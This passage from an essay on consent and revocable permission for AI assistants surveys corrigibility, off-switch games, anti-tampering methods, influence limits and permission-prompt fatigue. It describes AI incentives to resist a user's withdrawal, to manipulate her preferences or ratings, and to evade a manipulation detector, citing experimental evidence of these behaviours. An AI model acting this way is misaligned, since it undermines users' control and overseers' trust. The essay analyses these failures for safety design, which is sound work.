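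Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) treat this as part of a wider problem in *Corrigibility*. They call an AI *corrigible* if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though rational agents have default incentives to resist. Their main example is a shutdown button. Ana's right to withdraw is similar, but it switches off only one permission.

Suppose that one evening the assistant expects 500 more points if Ana leaves a permission in force and none if she withdraws it. She withdraws with probability q, and the designers then credit the assistant with C points. These are only numbers in its objective, so nobody pays anything. Its expected score is

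500(1 − q) + Cq.

Without compensation, the assistant gains 50 points by reducing q from 20% to 10%. If the compensation C is 500 points, it expects 500 points whatever q is, so it gains nothing by keeping her from withdrawing.

The amount has to be exactly right. If C is 400, the same reduction in q still gains the assistant 10 points. If C is 600, the assistant gains 10 points by making Ana ten percentage points more likely to withdraw, so it might ruin a few orders to get itself dismissed. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) discusses an AI whose goal is to be shut down. It credits Soares and colleagues with the worry that such an AI would manipulate people into shutting it down, but argues that this problem is not so serious. For Ana's assistant, designers would have to match C to the assistant's own forecast of its loss and update C whenever that forecast changes.

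Arbital's *Utility indifference* sets three conditions for a switch of this kind. The AI must have no incentive to prevent people from pressing it, no incentive to make them press it, and an incentive to keep it working, even if the AI can modify itself. Correct compensation meets the first two conditions but gives the assistant no reason to repair a broken withdrawal page. Soares and colleagues also wanted the shutdown behaviour to carry over to any new subsystems the AI creates. According to *New paper* (2014), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of their work, no proposal had yet met all their requirements.

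Once q drops out of the formula, the assistant plans as though Ana will never withdraw. So it has no reason to keep her account with the old mill open, though she would need that account if she dismissed the assistant.

Designers could compensate the assistant for refusals too. In the earlier example, a sale was worth 100 points and keeping the premises 40. If Ana's refusal earned it 60 extra points, the assistant would score 100 either way and would still need her permission to sell. It would gain nothing by exaggerating the state of the roof, but also nothing by explaining the figures clearly.

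### The off-switch game

Compensation is meant to leave the assistant no worse off when Ana withdraws, as if her withdrawal were a power cut. But Ana usually withdraws for a reason, and her reason may show that the assistant has misjudged what she wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that treats being switched off as evidence that it has misjudged what a person wants.

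A robot is considering a plan whose value to a human is U. Its objective is to maximize U, but it is uncertain of U's value. It can carry out the plan at once, propose it and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, a rational human lets it proceed when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative.

Suppose the assistant thinks a reorganization has a 60% chance of being worth 40 to Ana and a 40% chance of being worth −50.

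| Choice | Expected value to Ana |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 50 = 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Propose and wait, if Ana always decides correctly | 0.6 × 40 = 24 |

Waiting is worth 20 points more than acting at once, because Ana will stop the plan in the cases where it would hurt her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

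Real people make mistakes. If Ana judges both good and bad plans correctly with probability r, waiting for her decision is worth 24r − 20(1 − r). This is more than the 4 from acting at once only if r is above about 55%. Suppose that, after years of daily conversations, the assistant is 95% sure that the plan is worth 40. Acting at once is then worth 35.5, and waiting is better only if Ana is right more than about 94% of the time. An assistant that knows her well, or thinks it does, therefore has much less reason to accept her refusal.

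Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept some of this. They would not give an off switch to a toddler riding to preschool in a self-driving car. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out what the robot does for any beliefs it might have and any pattern of human irrationality, and finds that its choice depends on only five statistics. Designers could use such results to check when an assistant would stop deferring, but they would need a good estimate of how often Ana is wrong. If the assistant makes that estimate, it could conclude that her refusals are mistakes.

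The original game also assumes that the human knows how good the plan is for her. If Ana sees only the assistant's reports, she may refuse because they left something out. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies settings in which the players do not see everything.

A larger problem for consent is that U is fixed. While U is fixed, the robot has no reason to trick the human into a bad decision, because that would lower the quantity it tries to maximize. But if the assistant can change what Ana wants, and counts her new wants as her real ones, it can turn the −50 cases into +40 cases. Waiting is then worth 40 instead of 24, and she will say yes every time.

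### Asking about an act that did not happen

An act may distort the ratings given after it. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) give the example of a personal assistant that learns to make its user easier to satisfy. Their remedy is for the AI to draw two actions independently from its current policy at each step. It carries out one, asks a person how desirable the other would be, and learns only from her answer.

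Suppose the assistant can give Ana an honest report, which she would normally rate 6, or a rosy one, which she would normally rate 4. The rosy report also improves her mood so much that she adds 5 points to whatever she rates next.

| | After an honest report | After a rosy report | Average, if each is equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| She rates honest reports | 6 | 11 | 8.5 |
| She rates rosy reports | 4 | 9 | 6.5 |

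If the assistant asks only about the report it has just given, rosy reports outscore honest ones 9 to 6. With decoupling, honest reports score 2 points higher, which is the true difference. Her good mood still raises her ratings, but it raises both equally.

Uesato and colleagues prove their results by assuming that tampering adds the same amount to every answer regardless of the question, which they think is too strong an assumption for many real settings. Suppose the rosy report adds 5 points only to Ana's rating of rosy reports. If the assistant gives such reports a fraction p of the time, they average 4 + 5p, which is more than 6 once p exceeds 40%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their method may still work if an AI seldom takes actions that improve those actions' own ratings. An assistant that has slowly made Ana want to retire has raised her opinion of selling in particular, and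 decoupling may miss this kind of influence.

The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks encoded the agent's feedback, and the agent could push the blocks. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent tampered with them in 78% of episodes and collected almost nothing. Agents that learned from approval of their own actions tampered in 18% or 26% of episodes, depending on the learning algorithm, and decoupling reduced this to 6% or 12%. The lower rate matched that of an agent trained on feedback it could not alter, which also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes.

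The approval in this experiment came from a pre-trained network that knew the task well. Ana's task would be harder because she would have to judge acts that never took place, and her judgment would be a forecast. A year after the sale, she can say what life without a bakery is like, but under decoupled approval she would be judging a sale that the assistant had not made. Her answer would be protected from the assistant's influence, but it would lack much of the hindsight that ratification was meant to provide.

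### Scoring by Ana as she would have been

Designers can also score the assistant by how Ana would have judged its acts if it had not influenced her. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of the world *delicate*, political beliefs for example, if it is hard to specify what it should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. A path-specific objective gives the AI credit for the effects of its actions, except effects that pass through the delicate part.

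Let Z be Ana's cognitive state. An ordinary objective scores action a in a world where Z responds to a. A path-specific objective scores the action in a simulation where Z develops as it would have under some default action, while everything else responds to a. Under the path-specific objective, the assistant gets credit for finding better flour but gains nothing by making Ana less fussy about bread.

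Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. Someone is standing on the short path beside a river. The short path earns 10 points and the long path 1, so an ordinary robot pushes the person into the river. If the person's position counts as delicate, the robot plans as though pushing would not clear the way, so it takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the robot takes the short path. Similarly, Ana's assistant would have no incentive to exhaust her, but it might still ask for her signature on an evening when she was already exhausted.

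The designers have to estimate how Z would have developed. They can simulate a trusted default policy, assume a rule for how people normally change, or freeze Z as it is. The estimate must not depend on what the assistant does, because the assistant would then regain its incentive to influence Ana. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone cannot identify the relevant effects beyond a single step. Designers would need a simulation or further assumptions about the causal relationships in the real case.

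Even a perfect estimate would only remove the assistant's incentive to influence Ana. The method is safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a simulated recommender system whose users came to like whatever topics it showed them. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Ana's assistant could likewise change her by running the bakery so well that she loses the habit of running it herself.

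Carroll and colleagues' natural shifts reward uses the same idea. It pushed Derek into poetry because, if he had never become a poet, he would have kept wanting to be one. Ana's experience after the sale would likewise not affect the score.

### Can the assistant choose what it learns?

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an AI that learns its objective while already acting on it. In the paper's example, a child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends, and a banker earns rewards more easily than a doctor. Whether the child can exploit this depends on what the parents would recommend.

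| What the parents would say | What the child can do | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| The mother would say banker and the father doctor | Choose the answer by choosing whom to ask | Riggable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Change which answer comes up, but not the average result | Unriggable but influenceable |
| They always agree, and either answer is equally likely | Only find out what they think | Uninfluenceable |

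A learning process is *unriggable* if, at every stage, the average of the reward functions the AI might learn does not depend on the policy it follows from then on. It is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment determine which reward function is right, so the AI's actions can only provide evidence about those facts. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse is not always true.

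Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white and tries to make white win, or plays black and tries to make black win. Before the toss, the program can swap the goals but not the sides. Swapping leaves each goal with a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But after swapping, the program will always be trying to lose, which is much easier than winning.

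Riggable learning can also discourage an agent from asking questions. In one simulation, both parents would have recommended becoming a doctor, worth 1 point, while a banker's money was worth 10. An agent that asked nobody treated the two careers as equally likely to be right, so it went straight for the money. It expected 4.9 points after a small penalty for moving, but scored −0.1 by the parents' standard. The agent could predict their answer but expected a higher score if it didn't hear it, like an assistant that avoids reminding Ana of a permission.

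Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any such process uninfluenceable. Suppose an AI must follow an instruction in an envelope. It can't change an instruction someone wrote an hour ago, but if someone will write the instruction in an hour, the AI can write its own first. If the AI must instead follow what someone *would have written* in an hour had nobody turned it on, it gains nothing by forging a message. In Ana's case, the assistant would have to learn what she would have wanted a year later without it.

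According to Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a problem for revocable consent because Ana's right to withdraw is supposed to let her modify the assistant's permissions at any time. Designers could keep that right outside the objective, as a limit on what the assistant may do, while the assistant learns its goals through a process it cannot influence. But the assistant would still gain by persuading her not to use the right, unless the designers also compensated it for withdrawal.

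### What happens to what Ana has learned?

Influence can also be welcome. Suppose the assistant finds a public notice that the street outside the bakery will close for two years, and tells Ana. She now has a good reason for wanting to sell. The protections differ greatly in how they treat that reason.

| Protection | Does her new reason count in the score? | Does the assistant gain by telling her? |
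|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Yes | No |
| Off-switch game | Yes | Yes, if the news will improve her decision |
| Decoupled approval | Yes | Only if she approves of being told |
| Path-specific objective, with her beliefs and values both delicate | No | No |
| Path-specific objective, with only her values delicate | Yes | Yes |
| Uninfluenceable learning of what she would have wanted without the assistant | Only if she would have heard anyway | No |

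Under the strictest versions, the assistant serves Ana as she would be if she had never heard about the street closure. Treating only her values as delicate seems better, because she can then benefit from new facts. But the assistant would then have an incentive to mislead her, for instance by mentioning the closure but not the compensation for affected shops. Values also usually change when beliefs do. A month of worrying about the closure could make Ana tired of baking, and designers would have to decide which part of that change to count. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that choosing what to treat as delicate is a complicated ethical decision.

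A better baseline might be what Ana would have decided with advice from an independent surveyor. The notice would then count if a competent surveyor would have found it. However, the assistant would still have to predict what Ana would have said with that advice, so it would again be relying on hypothetical consent. If the decision is important enough, it is safer to hire the surveyor.

### Can anyone measure a limit on influence?

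Designers could limit the AI's influence rather than rule it out entirely. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that AI systems inevitably affect what people want, so alignment should govern that influence. In their framework, an AI tries to improve its estimate of a person's well-being while meeting several constraints. One, *reflective endorsement*, requires that the person, judging from her final state, not be too dissatisfied with what happened. Another, *bounded influence*, requires that her preferences not move too far from where they would have been under a baseline policy.

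The combination addresses the weakness of final reward. Influenced Bob would endorse the conspiracy theories, but turning him into a believer would exceed any sensible limit on influence. Ana could still learn from experience, and her later judgment would count as long as the assistant had not changed her too much. Another constraint, *epistemic integrity*, requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences not be expected to grow, which would rule out lying about the roof.

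Let Δ(t) be the distance between the person's average preferences at time t under the AI's policy and under the baseline. The proposed limit requires the sum of Δ(t) over the whole period to be at most a budget B, and each Δ(t) to stay below a maximum.

The budget penalizes lasting influence, which is useful because a cooling-off period favours that kind of influence. If the influence is added up daily over a year, the travel story in the cooling-off example would use about 2,100 points of the budget and the change in Ana's self-image about 4,400. Under a tight budget, an optimizer choosing between them would have to choose the travel story, whose effect mostly fades.

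But the formula compares averages, which can hide large effects. Suppose a good offer is as likely to arrive as not, and the assistant makes Ana 20 points keener to sell if it arrives and 20 points less keen if it doesn't. Her average preference has not moved, so Δ is 0, even though the assistant steers her in both cases. Kanwal and Tran intend the maximum to limit the speed of change, but it limits her distance from the baseline at each moment, so the assistant could use up nearly the whole allowance in one conversation.

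Measurement is harder still, because nobody can observe Ana's preferences directly and asking about them can change them. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people judged a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survived than when told how many died. Ana's baseline is also unobservable, because she cannot spend the same year without the assistant. Kanwal and Tran leave open the choice of baseline, distance measure and tolerances, but suggest that a human tutor might be the right comparison in education.

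Researchers could measure *average* influence by giving the assistant to a random half of a large group. If people's inclination to sell has a standard deviation of 20 points, they would need about 1,570 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 2 points at the usual 5% significance level. A company with millions of users could easily do this, but the experiment could still miss the targeting that Williams and colleagues found. If an assistant shifts 2% of its users by 50 points and has no effect on the rest, the average moves by only 1 point.

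A limit on influence could therefore work as a safety test for a product before and after release, but it can't show that Ana's own approval is free of influence, as ratification would require.

### A valuer, a logbook and a separate asker

Institutions can protect Ana's answer without measuring her preferences. The most direct way is to involve someone the assistant has not advised. Before she ratifies the sale, an independent valuer could inspect the building, get any rejected offers directly from the bidders and discuss the figures with her in private. This would give her the material facts that agency law requires.

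The valuer could also have a veto. Suppose Ana would approve a bad sale 60% of the time and the valuer 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will approve it only 12% of the time. If the valuer reads nothing but the assistant's file and agrees whenever Ana does, both will approve it 60% of the time. Their mistakes also stop being independent if the valuer consults another copy of the same AI, or if the assistant can choose which valuer to hire. The valuer's approval can only confirm Ana's, because he doesn't own the bakery.

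A record of influence would help him judge how Ana reached her answer. It should contain what she wrote about the bakery before the assistant arrived, every later conversation, and the letters and offers that reached the assistant. Someone other than the assistant has to keep it. Comparing the letters and offers with what the assistant passed on could reveal omissions that the conversations alone would not show. The record might also show that the assistant mentioned travel only on days when equipment had failed, although it could not prove that those remarks changed her mind.

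Training the assistant against such a record by penalizing signs of manipulation could teach it to manipulate in ways the record doesn't show. Uesato and colleagues trained a detector that caught every episode of tampering by a separate, ordinary agent, then penalized a new agent whenever the detector fired. The new agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% of all episodes it did so without setting off the detector. It would be safer to keep the record out of training and use it to decide whether Ana's approval should count, or whether she should keep the assistant at all.

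The third protection is to separate acting from asking. Kanwal and Tran's model distinguishes the AI's actions from the *interaction structure*, which is how the system presents information, frames options and asks for input. Designers and institutions control this structure in the model. At the bakery, one system could propose a sale, and another could ask Ana about it in a standard form, at a time she chose in advance. The second system would get no reward if she agreed. The acting system would then no longer choose how Ana hears the proposal (m in the earlier notation).

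The acting system would still affect the bakery Ana is thinking about. If it aimed to bring about the sale, it could let deliveries slip, so that even a neutral question would reach her after a miserable month. Separating the asking system from the acting one also fails if developers train both on whether the sale goes through, because both then have the same incentive. And if the acting system still talks with Ana every morning, the standard form controls only the last conversation about the sale.

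### Does only a smaller difference in power help?

Kumar suspects in *Consent across power differentials* that perhaps only a smaller difference in power would solve the problem. He would combine this with truly joint decisions, and asks how unequal parties could work out together what form those decisions should take. Ana would face this problem if her assistant helped design the rules meant to protect her from it.

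The technical protections mostly leave the assistant's power intact and try to remove its reasons for using that power against the user. This can help a lot, because even a very persuasive assistant doesn't gain by keeping a permission if it is correctly compensated. But designers have to get the compensation, the baseline or the model of human error right, and a mistake can do more harm when the assistant is more powerful. Side effects also remain, as the recommender experiment showed.

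Institutional protections are closer to what Kumar recommends because each removes one of the assistant's powers. The valuer ends its control over the facts, the outside record its control over the history, and the separate asker its control over the question. Kumar also counts support from other people as a form of power, and Ana gains some of that from having a valuer on her side. None of this requires her to match the assistant's intelligence or speed. A patient can refuse an operation even though her surgeon knows far more, partly because she can get a second opinion and leave the hospital.

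So Kumar is right that good intentions and clever objectives are not enough, but the most important power is the assistant's power over the particular decision. For a sale, other people can reduce that power considerably by checking the price, delaying the signature and talking to Ana without the assistant. They can do much less about a year of conversations that has changed how she feels about her work, because the assistant can still predict her better than she can predict it. If she wants to protect those feelings too, she needs to set limits from the beginning on what it talks to her about.

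## How much inaction and delay do these repairs cause?

An independent valuer, a separate asker and a two-week wait would protect Ana from a bad sale but delay a good one just as much. A consent-based objective can lose useful work in four ways. Ana spends time answering requests, the assistant waits for agreements to take effect, one person vetoes a plan that everyone else wants, and people give up projects because someone might later withdraw permission.

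### Two hundred requests a day

Demski thought it impractical for a robot to ask before every movement, and office work has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the assistant does 200 small things a day, such as sending an email or moving a delivery, and Ana needs two minutes to understand and approve each one. Approving them all would take her about 6.7 hours a day, so she might as well do the work herself. If the assistant asked about only ten of them, she would spend 20 minutes.

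In practice, people answer much faster than this. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without software backgrounds supervise an AI agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The 34 participants who had to approve every action spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 requests, or about eight seconds each. At that speed, Ana could answer 200 requests in 26 minutes instead of hours, but she would think less about each one, which would lower the quality of her consent.

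Medical researchers worried about this before AI agents existed. *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* reports Manson and O'Neill's argument that consent can become a ritual that authorizes the research and relieves researchers of further duties without protecting anyone's autonomy. Norval and Henderson (2019), in *Automating dynamic consent decisions for the processing of social media data*, note that repeated requests under dynamic consent may cause "consent fatigue" and lead participants to drop out. For biobanks, there is still more concern about consent fatigue than evidence of it. The donors who ignored their notices in the CTRL trial may have been tired of them or content. *Designing and Evaluating Granular Consent for Data Sharing in Cardiac Disease Prevention* (2026) reports that older heart patients wanted better control over their data but fewer choices to make.

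### What users do with permission prompts

Much better evidence comes from coding agents, which write and run software and usually ask before they change files or execute commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. This could mean that most requests are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do refuse some kinds of request.

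Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses them, and that 62% of users have either used this mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users let the agent approve everything in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users gave it more autonomy.

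To test how carefully people read the prompts, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. People may also be less careful with a test project than with their own work, but the decline during a session is consistent with fatigue.

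Yan's participants did much better, blocking about 60% of the actions that went beyond their instructions. But they saw only 18 requests, all in plain language, and seven of those went too far, while Anthropic's testers had to notice a single dangerous command among many routine ones. The comparison is rough, but it suggests Ana is more likely to stop the sale of her premises if the assistant hasn't already asked her about forty deliveries that morning.

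People's own accounts are only slightly more reassuring. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. In the user study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people said they chose "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts.

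*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents handling users' files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt had shown a command without explaining what it would do to the files. For example, someone who approves running a setup script authorizes whatever code the script contains. *A Value-Driven Approach to the Online Consent Conundrum* (2025) cites Richards and Hartzog's view that effective consent requires requests to be infrequent and their risks to be vivid. Most permission prompts are frequent and don't make their risks vivid.

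### Waiting, and projects that never start

A cooling-off period takes little of Ana's time but delays her projects. If the reorganization has six steps in sequence, each with a 14-day wait, the waits alone take 84 days. Other people may not be willing to wait that long. If each step depends on an offer that has a 20% chance of lapsing during the wait, the chance that all six offers remain open is only 26%.

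Running the waits at the same time would reduce the delay to 14 days, but Ana would have to approve the sixth step before seeing the result of the first. Requiring a wait only before steps she can't reverse would be better. If there are two of these, the delay would be 28 days.

The right to withdraw can also stop a project before it begins. Suppose a mill must spend $6,000 on equipment to make a special flour for Ana, and will earn $10,000 from it at the end of the year if she is still a customer. If there is a 5% chance each month that she leaves, the chance that she stays all year is 54%. The mill can then expect to earn only about $5,400, so it turns the project down. It would accept only if her chance of leaving were below about 4% a month. Ana's consent record would not show this loss, because nobody refused or withdrew consent.

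Withdrawal can also affect people who want to continue. *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* notes that removing one person's information may reduce the value of everyone else's, since large biobanks get their value from linking so much data. It asks why the autonomy of someone who leaves should take priority over that of those who stay. At the bakery, Ana could promise to cover part of the mill's equipment costs if she left early. This makes leaving more expensive, so the payment should not exceed what the mill has spent because of her promise, or it would penalize her for changing her mind.

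### When everyone has a veto

So far, only Ana's consent has counted, but longer opening hours would also affect her bakers, neighbours and delivery drivers. Suppose a plan needs the consent of everyone it affects, and each person independently has a 1% chance of objecting. With 100 people, the chance that nobody objects is 37%. With 1,000 people, it is about 0.004%.

| The plan goes ahead if… | 100 people | 1,000 people |
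|---|---|---|
| Nobody objects | 37% | 0.004% |
| At most one person objects | 74% | 0.05% |
| At most 2% of people object | 92% | More than 99% |

Tolerating one objection hardly helps the larger group, but tolerating a small percentage of objections helps a great deal. The figures would be less extreme if people objected for shared reasons, because their objections would then concentrate on fewer plans. They would be worse if people objected strategically, for instance to be paid for agreeing. The rule that gave every possible version of a person a veto often permitted only inaction, and giving every actual neighbour a veto can do the same.

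The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed this trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They distinguished *decision costs*, the time and bargaining it takes to reach agreement, from *external costs*, which a person bears when others make a decision against her wishes. Requiring more people to agree raises decision costs and lowers external costs, which fall to zero when everyone must agree. On their account, the best rule minimizes the sum of the two. Decision costs rise steeply near unanimity because each remaining holdout can demand large concessions.

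Suppose a plan affects 100 people, and each supporter gains 1 point while each objector loses 20. The rule with the highest total benefit would let the plan go ahead with up to four objections, since the 96 points gained outweigh the 80 lost. If each objector loses 60 points, the rule should allow only one objection, and if each loses 200, it should require unanimity. This leaves out the time and effort of bargaining, which would favour allowing more objections. A veto therefore makes sense when a plan could take someone's home or job, but not when it would slightly inconvenience them.

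A consent-based objective was supposed to avoid adding up gains and losses in this way. Buchanan and Tullock's solution was to seek consent to the rule itself. People may unanimously accept a majority rule for future decisions if they don't yet know which side they will be on. Ana's staff and neighbours could agree, for example, that two thirds of them can change the opening hours but that nobody's job can change without that person's consent. But this would be one-time consent, with the usual weaknesses. For instance, someone who moves in next door a year later would not have agreed to the rule.

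### What should silence mean?

People with a veto often don't reply. Suppose the assistant sends Ana 100 requests, and she answers 40 and approves 36. If the assistant treats silence as a no, it goes ahead with only those 36 acts. If it treats silence as a yes, it goes ahead with 96, including 60 that nobody has approved.

If she would have refused the unanswered requests at the same rate, one in ten, treating silence as refusal would block 54 acts that she wanted, whereas treating it as consent would allow six that she didn't. Treating silence as consent might be better if the six were flour orders, but not if one of them was the sale of her building.

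In *Expanding the boundaries of previously obtained informed consent in research*, Lutomski, Rainey and colleagues (2023) discussed this problem with 36 women from a Dutch breast-screening study. The women had consented only to research on breast cancer, and the researchers wanted to use their data more widely. The women saw the practical value of an informed opt-out, in which researchers explain what they plan to do and go ahead unless someone objects. But they wanted to choose who could receive their data, and to update their consent after an agreed period, such as ten years.

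These women may have wanted more involvement than most, since they had volunteered for a group discussion. Only 16 of the first 250 women that Lutomski and colleagues invited responded. Answering a consent request takes much less effort than joining a discussion, so more people would probably do it. But the study had collected about 67,000 mammograms, and if researchers had to treat silence as refusal, they could lose access to many of them because people hadn't opened an email.

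The assistant could treat silence as consent only when the act is easy to reverse and Ana has seen the notice. For anything else, it would have to wait for an answer. It could also get a larger share of its requests answered by sending fewer of them. Someone who ignores 60 out of 100 requests might well answer nine if sent only ten.

### Harm from doing nothing

The assistant never needs consent to leave things as they are, which can be bad for people who never agreed to the existing situation. For example, bakers can develop asthma from breathing flour dust. Suppose the assistant proposes better ventilation, which requires the consent of Ana, the landlord and the neighbours upstairs. If the approvals take 84 days, the bakers keep breathing the dust during that time. If a neighbour refuses because of the noise, the bakers go on breathing it indefinitely.

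Demski noticed a similar problem in his own proposal. He wrote that a robot that respected autonomy absolutely might be unable to change a baby's diaper. Parents can consent for a baby, but nobody has comparable authority to consent to flour dust for the bakers.

Any consent rule needs at least one option that doesn't require agreement, even though requiring consent for inaction as well might seem fairer. Suppose inaction did require consent, and 100 people each had a 1% chance of objecting to the plan and, independently, a 1% chance of objecting to leaving things as they are. Each option would draw at least one objection 63% of the time, and both would 40% of the time, leaving the assistant with no permissible option.

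Doing nothing is usually the safest fallback, because it limits the damage an AI can do if it has misjudged a situation. An assistant that could override a refusal whenever inaction was harmful could also justify almost anything. But exempting inaction from the need for consent is a safety measure, and it doesn't mean that anyone has accepted the consequences. Designers could choose a different fallback for known hazards. For example, if nobody had approved a solution to the dust within two weeks, the assistant could refer the matter to a safety inspector. The bakers should also be able to make proposals, so that the assistant doesn't decide which harms are considered.

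### Asking only about what is hard to undo

The simplest way to reduce the number of requests is to match them to the stakes. Let p be the probability that Ana would object to an act, L the cost of putting it right, and c the cost of asking her. The assistant should ask if

p × L > c.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that she would object to a flour order, which would take ten minutes to correct. The expected loss from not asking is 0.2 minutes, less than the two minutes it takes to ask, so the assistant should place the order without asking. If the same 2% chance applied to losing a supplier, who would take her 300 minutes to replace, the expected loss would be six minutes, and the assistant should ask. For decisions about the premises, the loss L is so large that it should always ask.

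If 190 of the day's 200 acts are like the flour order, Ana would object to about four and spend 38 minutes correcting them. The ten requests would take another 20 minutes, bringing the total to just under an hour, compared with 6.7 hours if the assistant asked about everything.

Users of coding agents already make similar distinctions. Of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 76.6% checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools show more clearly whether users can reverse an action. Engineers can also make more actions safe to take without asking. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's claim that permission prompts fell by 84% when Claude Code could act freely inside a sandbox, an isolated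 environment that limits what the agent can affect. A reduction of that size would cut Ana's 200 requests to 32. But a sandbox protects only what it has been set up to protect, and it can't contain the effects of a signed contract.

Some acts that look reversible can't be undone. Nearly all of Salerno and colleagues' respondents were more willing to grant read-only access, which leaves files unchanged, but 61.7% would never let an agent see sensitive data. Once a supplier has seen Ana's accounts, she can't undo the disclosure, even though she could restore a deleted file from a backup.

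Small steps can also add up. The assistant might let one supplier's contract lapse, then leave a baker's job unfilled, then refer wedding orders to another shop. Ana could easily reverse any one of these, but after six months she might have little of her bakery left. L should therefore measure the cost of undoing everything the assistant has done since she last approved its plans. Someone other than the assistant should set p and L, because an assistant that gains from acting could underestimate both.

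### Standing permissions

Ana could also answer a whole class of requests in advance. Yan tested this by asking some participants, before the simulated day began, to set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

| | Approving each action (34 people) | Setting rules first (35 people) |
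|---|---|---|
| Requests during the day | 18 | 10.9 on average |
| Total time, including setting the rules | 142 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 39.6% |

The rules reduced the number of requests, but the difference in time could be due to chance, and participants with rules blocked much less overreach. Yan found that they mostly let it through when asked, rather than through careless "allow" rules. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They then approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% among participants who were asked to approve every action. For example, 17 of 23 allowed the agent to read private messages, compared with 12 of 34 in the other group.

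It is unclear why the rules had this effect. Setting them may have made participants feel protected and therefore less careful. The groups may also have differed slightly, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the group that set rules. The experiment lasted minutes and used an invented day, so rules might save more time over several months. But people who are reluctant to decide in advance will benefit little from them.

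Rules can also be too broad. Anthropic found that many Claude Code users had let the agent run any Python command, which is practically the same as allowing everything. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a narrower system called ConLeash, which reuses an earlier approval only within set limits. It let 41.9% of the agent's actions proceed without asking the user again, and 15 of 16 users preferred it to the ordinary prompts. The limited entries in Ana's consent record would work the same way.

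She should make such rules herself. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. If the assistant inferred permissions from her past approvals, forty that she gave while tired in December could authorize a year of purchases.

### Can a machine predict the answer?

Predicted consent would require even less of Ana's time. Norval and Henderson tested it with 67 people in the United Kingdom who used social media for health purposes. Each saw up to 100 items from their own Facebook profile, such as photos and status updates. They said whether it would be appropriate to share each one with a particular audience, such as researchers, clinicians or the general public. They said yes to 53% of the 4,660 requests.

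Norval and Henderson used these answers to train models that predicted whether a person would agree. How often someone had agreed to earlier requests was a much better predictor than the type of data or the audience. They set one model to share an item only when it was very confident, then tested it on 12 people whose answers it had not seen. It withheld 97.0% of the items that these people did not want to share, but shared only 32.7% of those they did want to share.

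Suppose Ana would approve half of 200 requests. At the same error rates, the assistant would carry out about 33 of the 100 acts she wanted and 3 of the 100 she didn't. One in twelve of its acts would be unwanted, and two thirds of the acts she wanted would not get done. A model set to act more readily would carry out more of both the wanted and the unwanted acts. Ana might be harder to predict than the Facebook users in the study, because it asked each person similar questions in a single session and did not test whether their answers changed over time.

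Several proposals combine prediction with asking. Norval and Henderson describe an earlier method that automates decisions for people whose answers match those of most others and keeps asking everyone else. This saves time for typical people, but those with unusual answers still get every request. *The Privacy Guardian Agent* (Freiberger, 2026) proposes an AI that makes routine privacy choices for a user, refers unclear or risky ones to her, and lets her review its reasoning. The AI would still have to judge which choices are routine.

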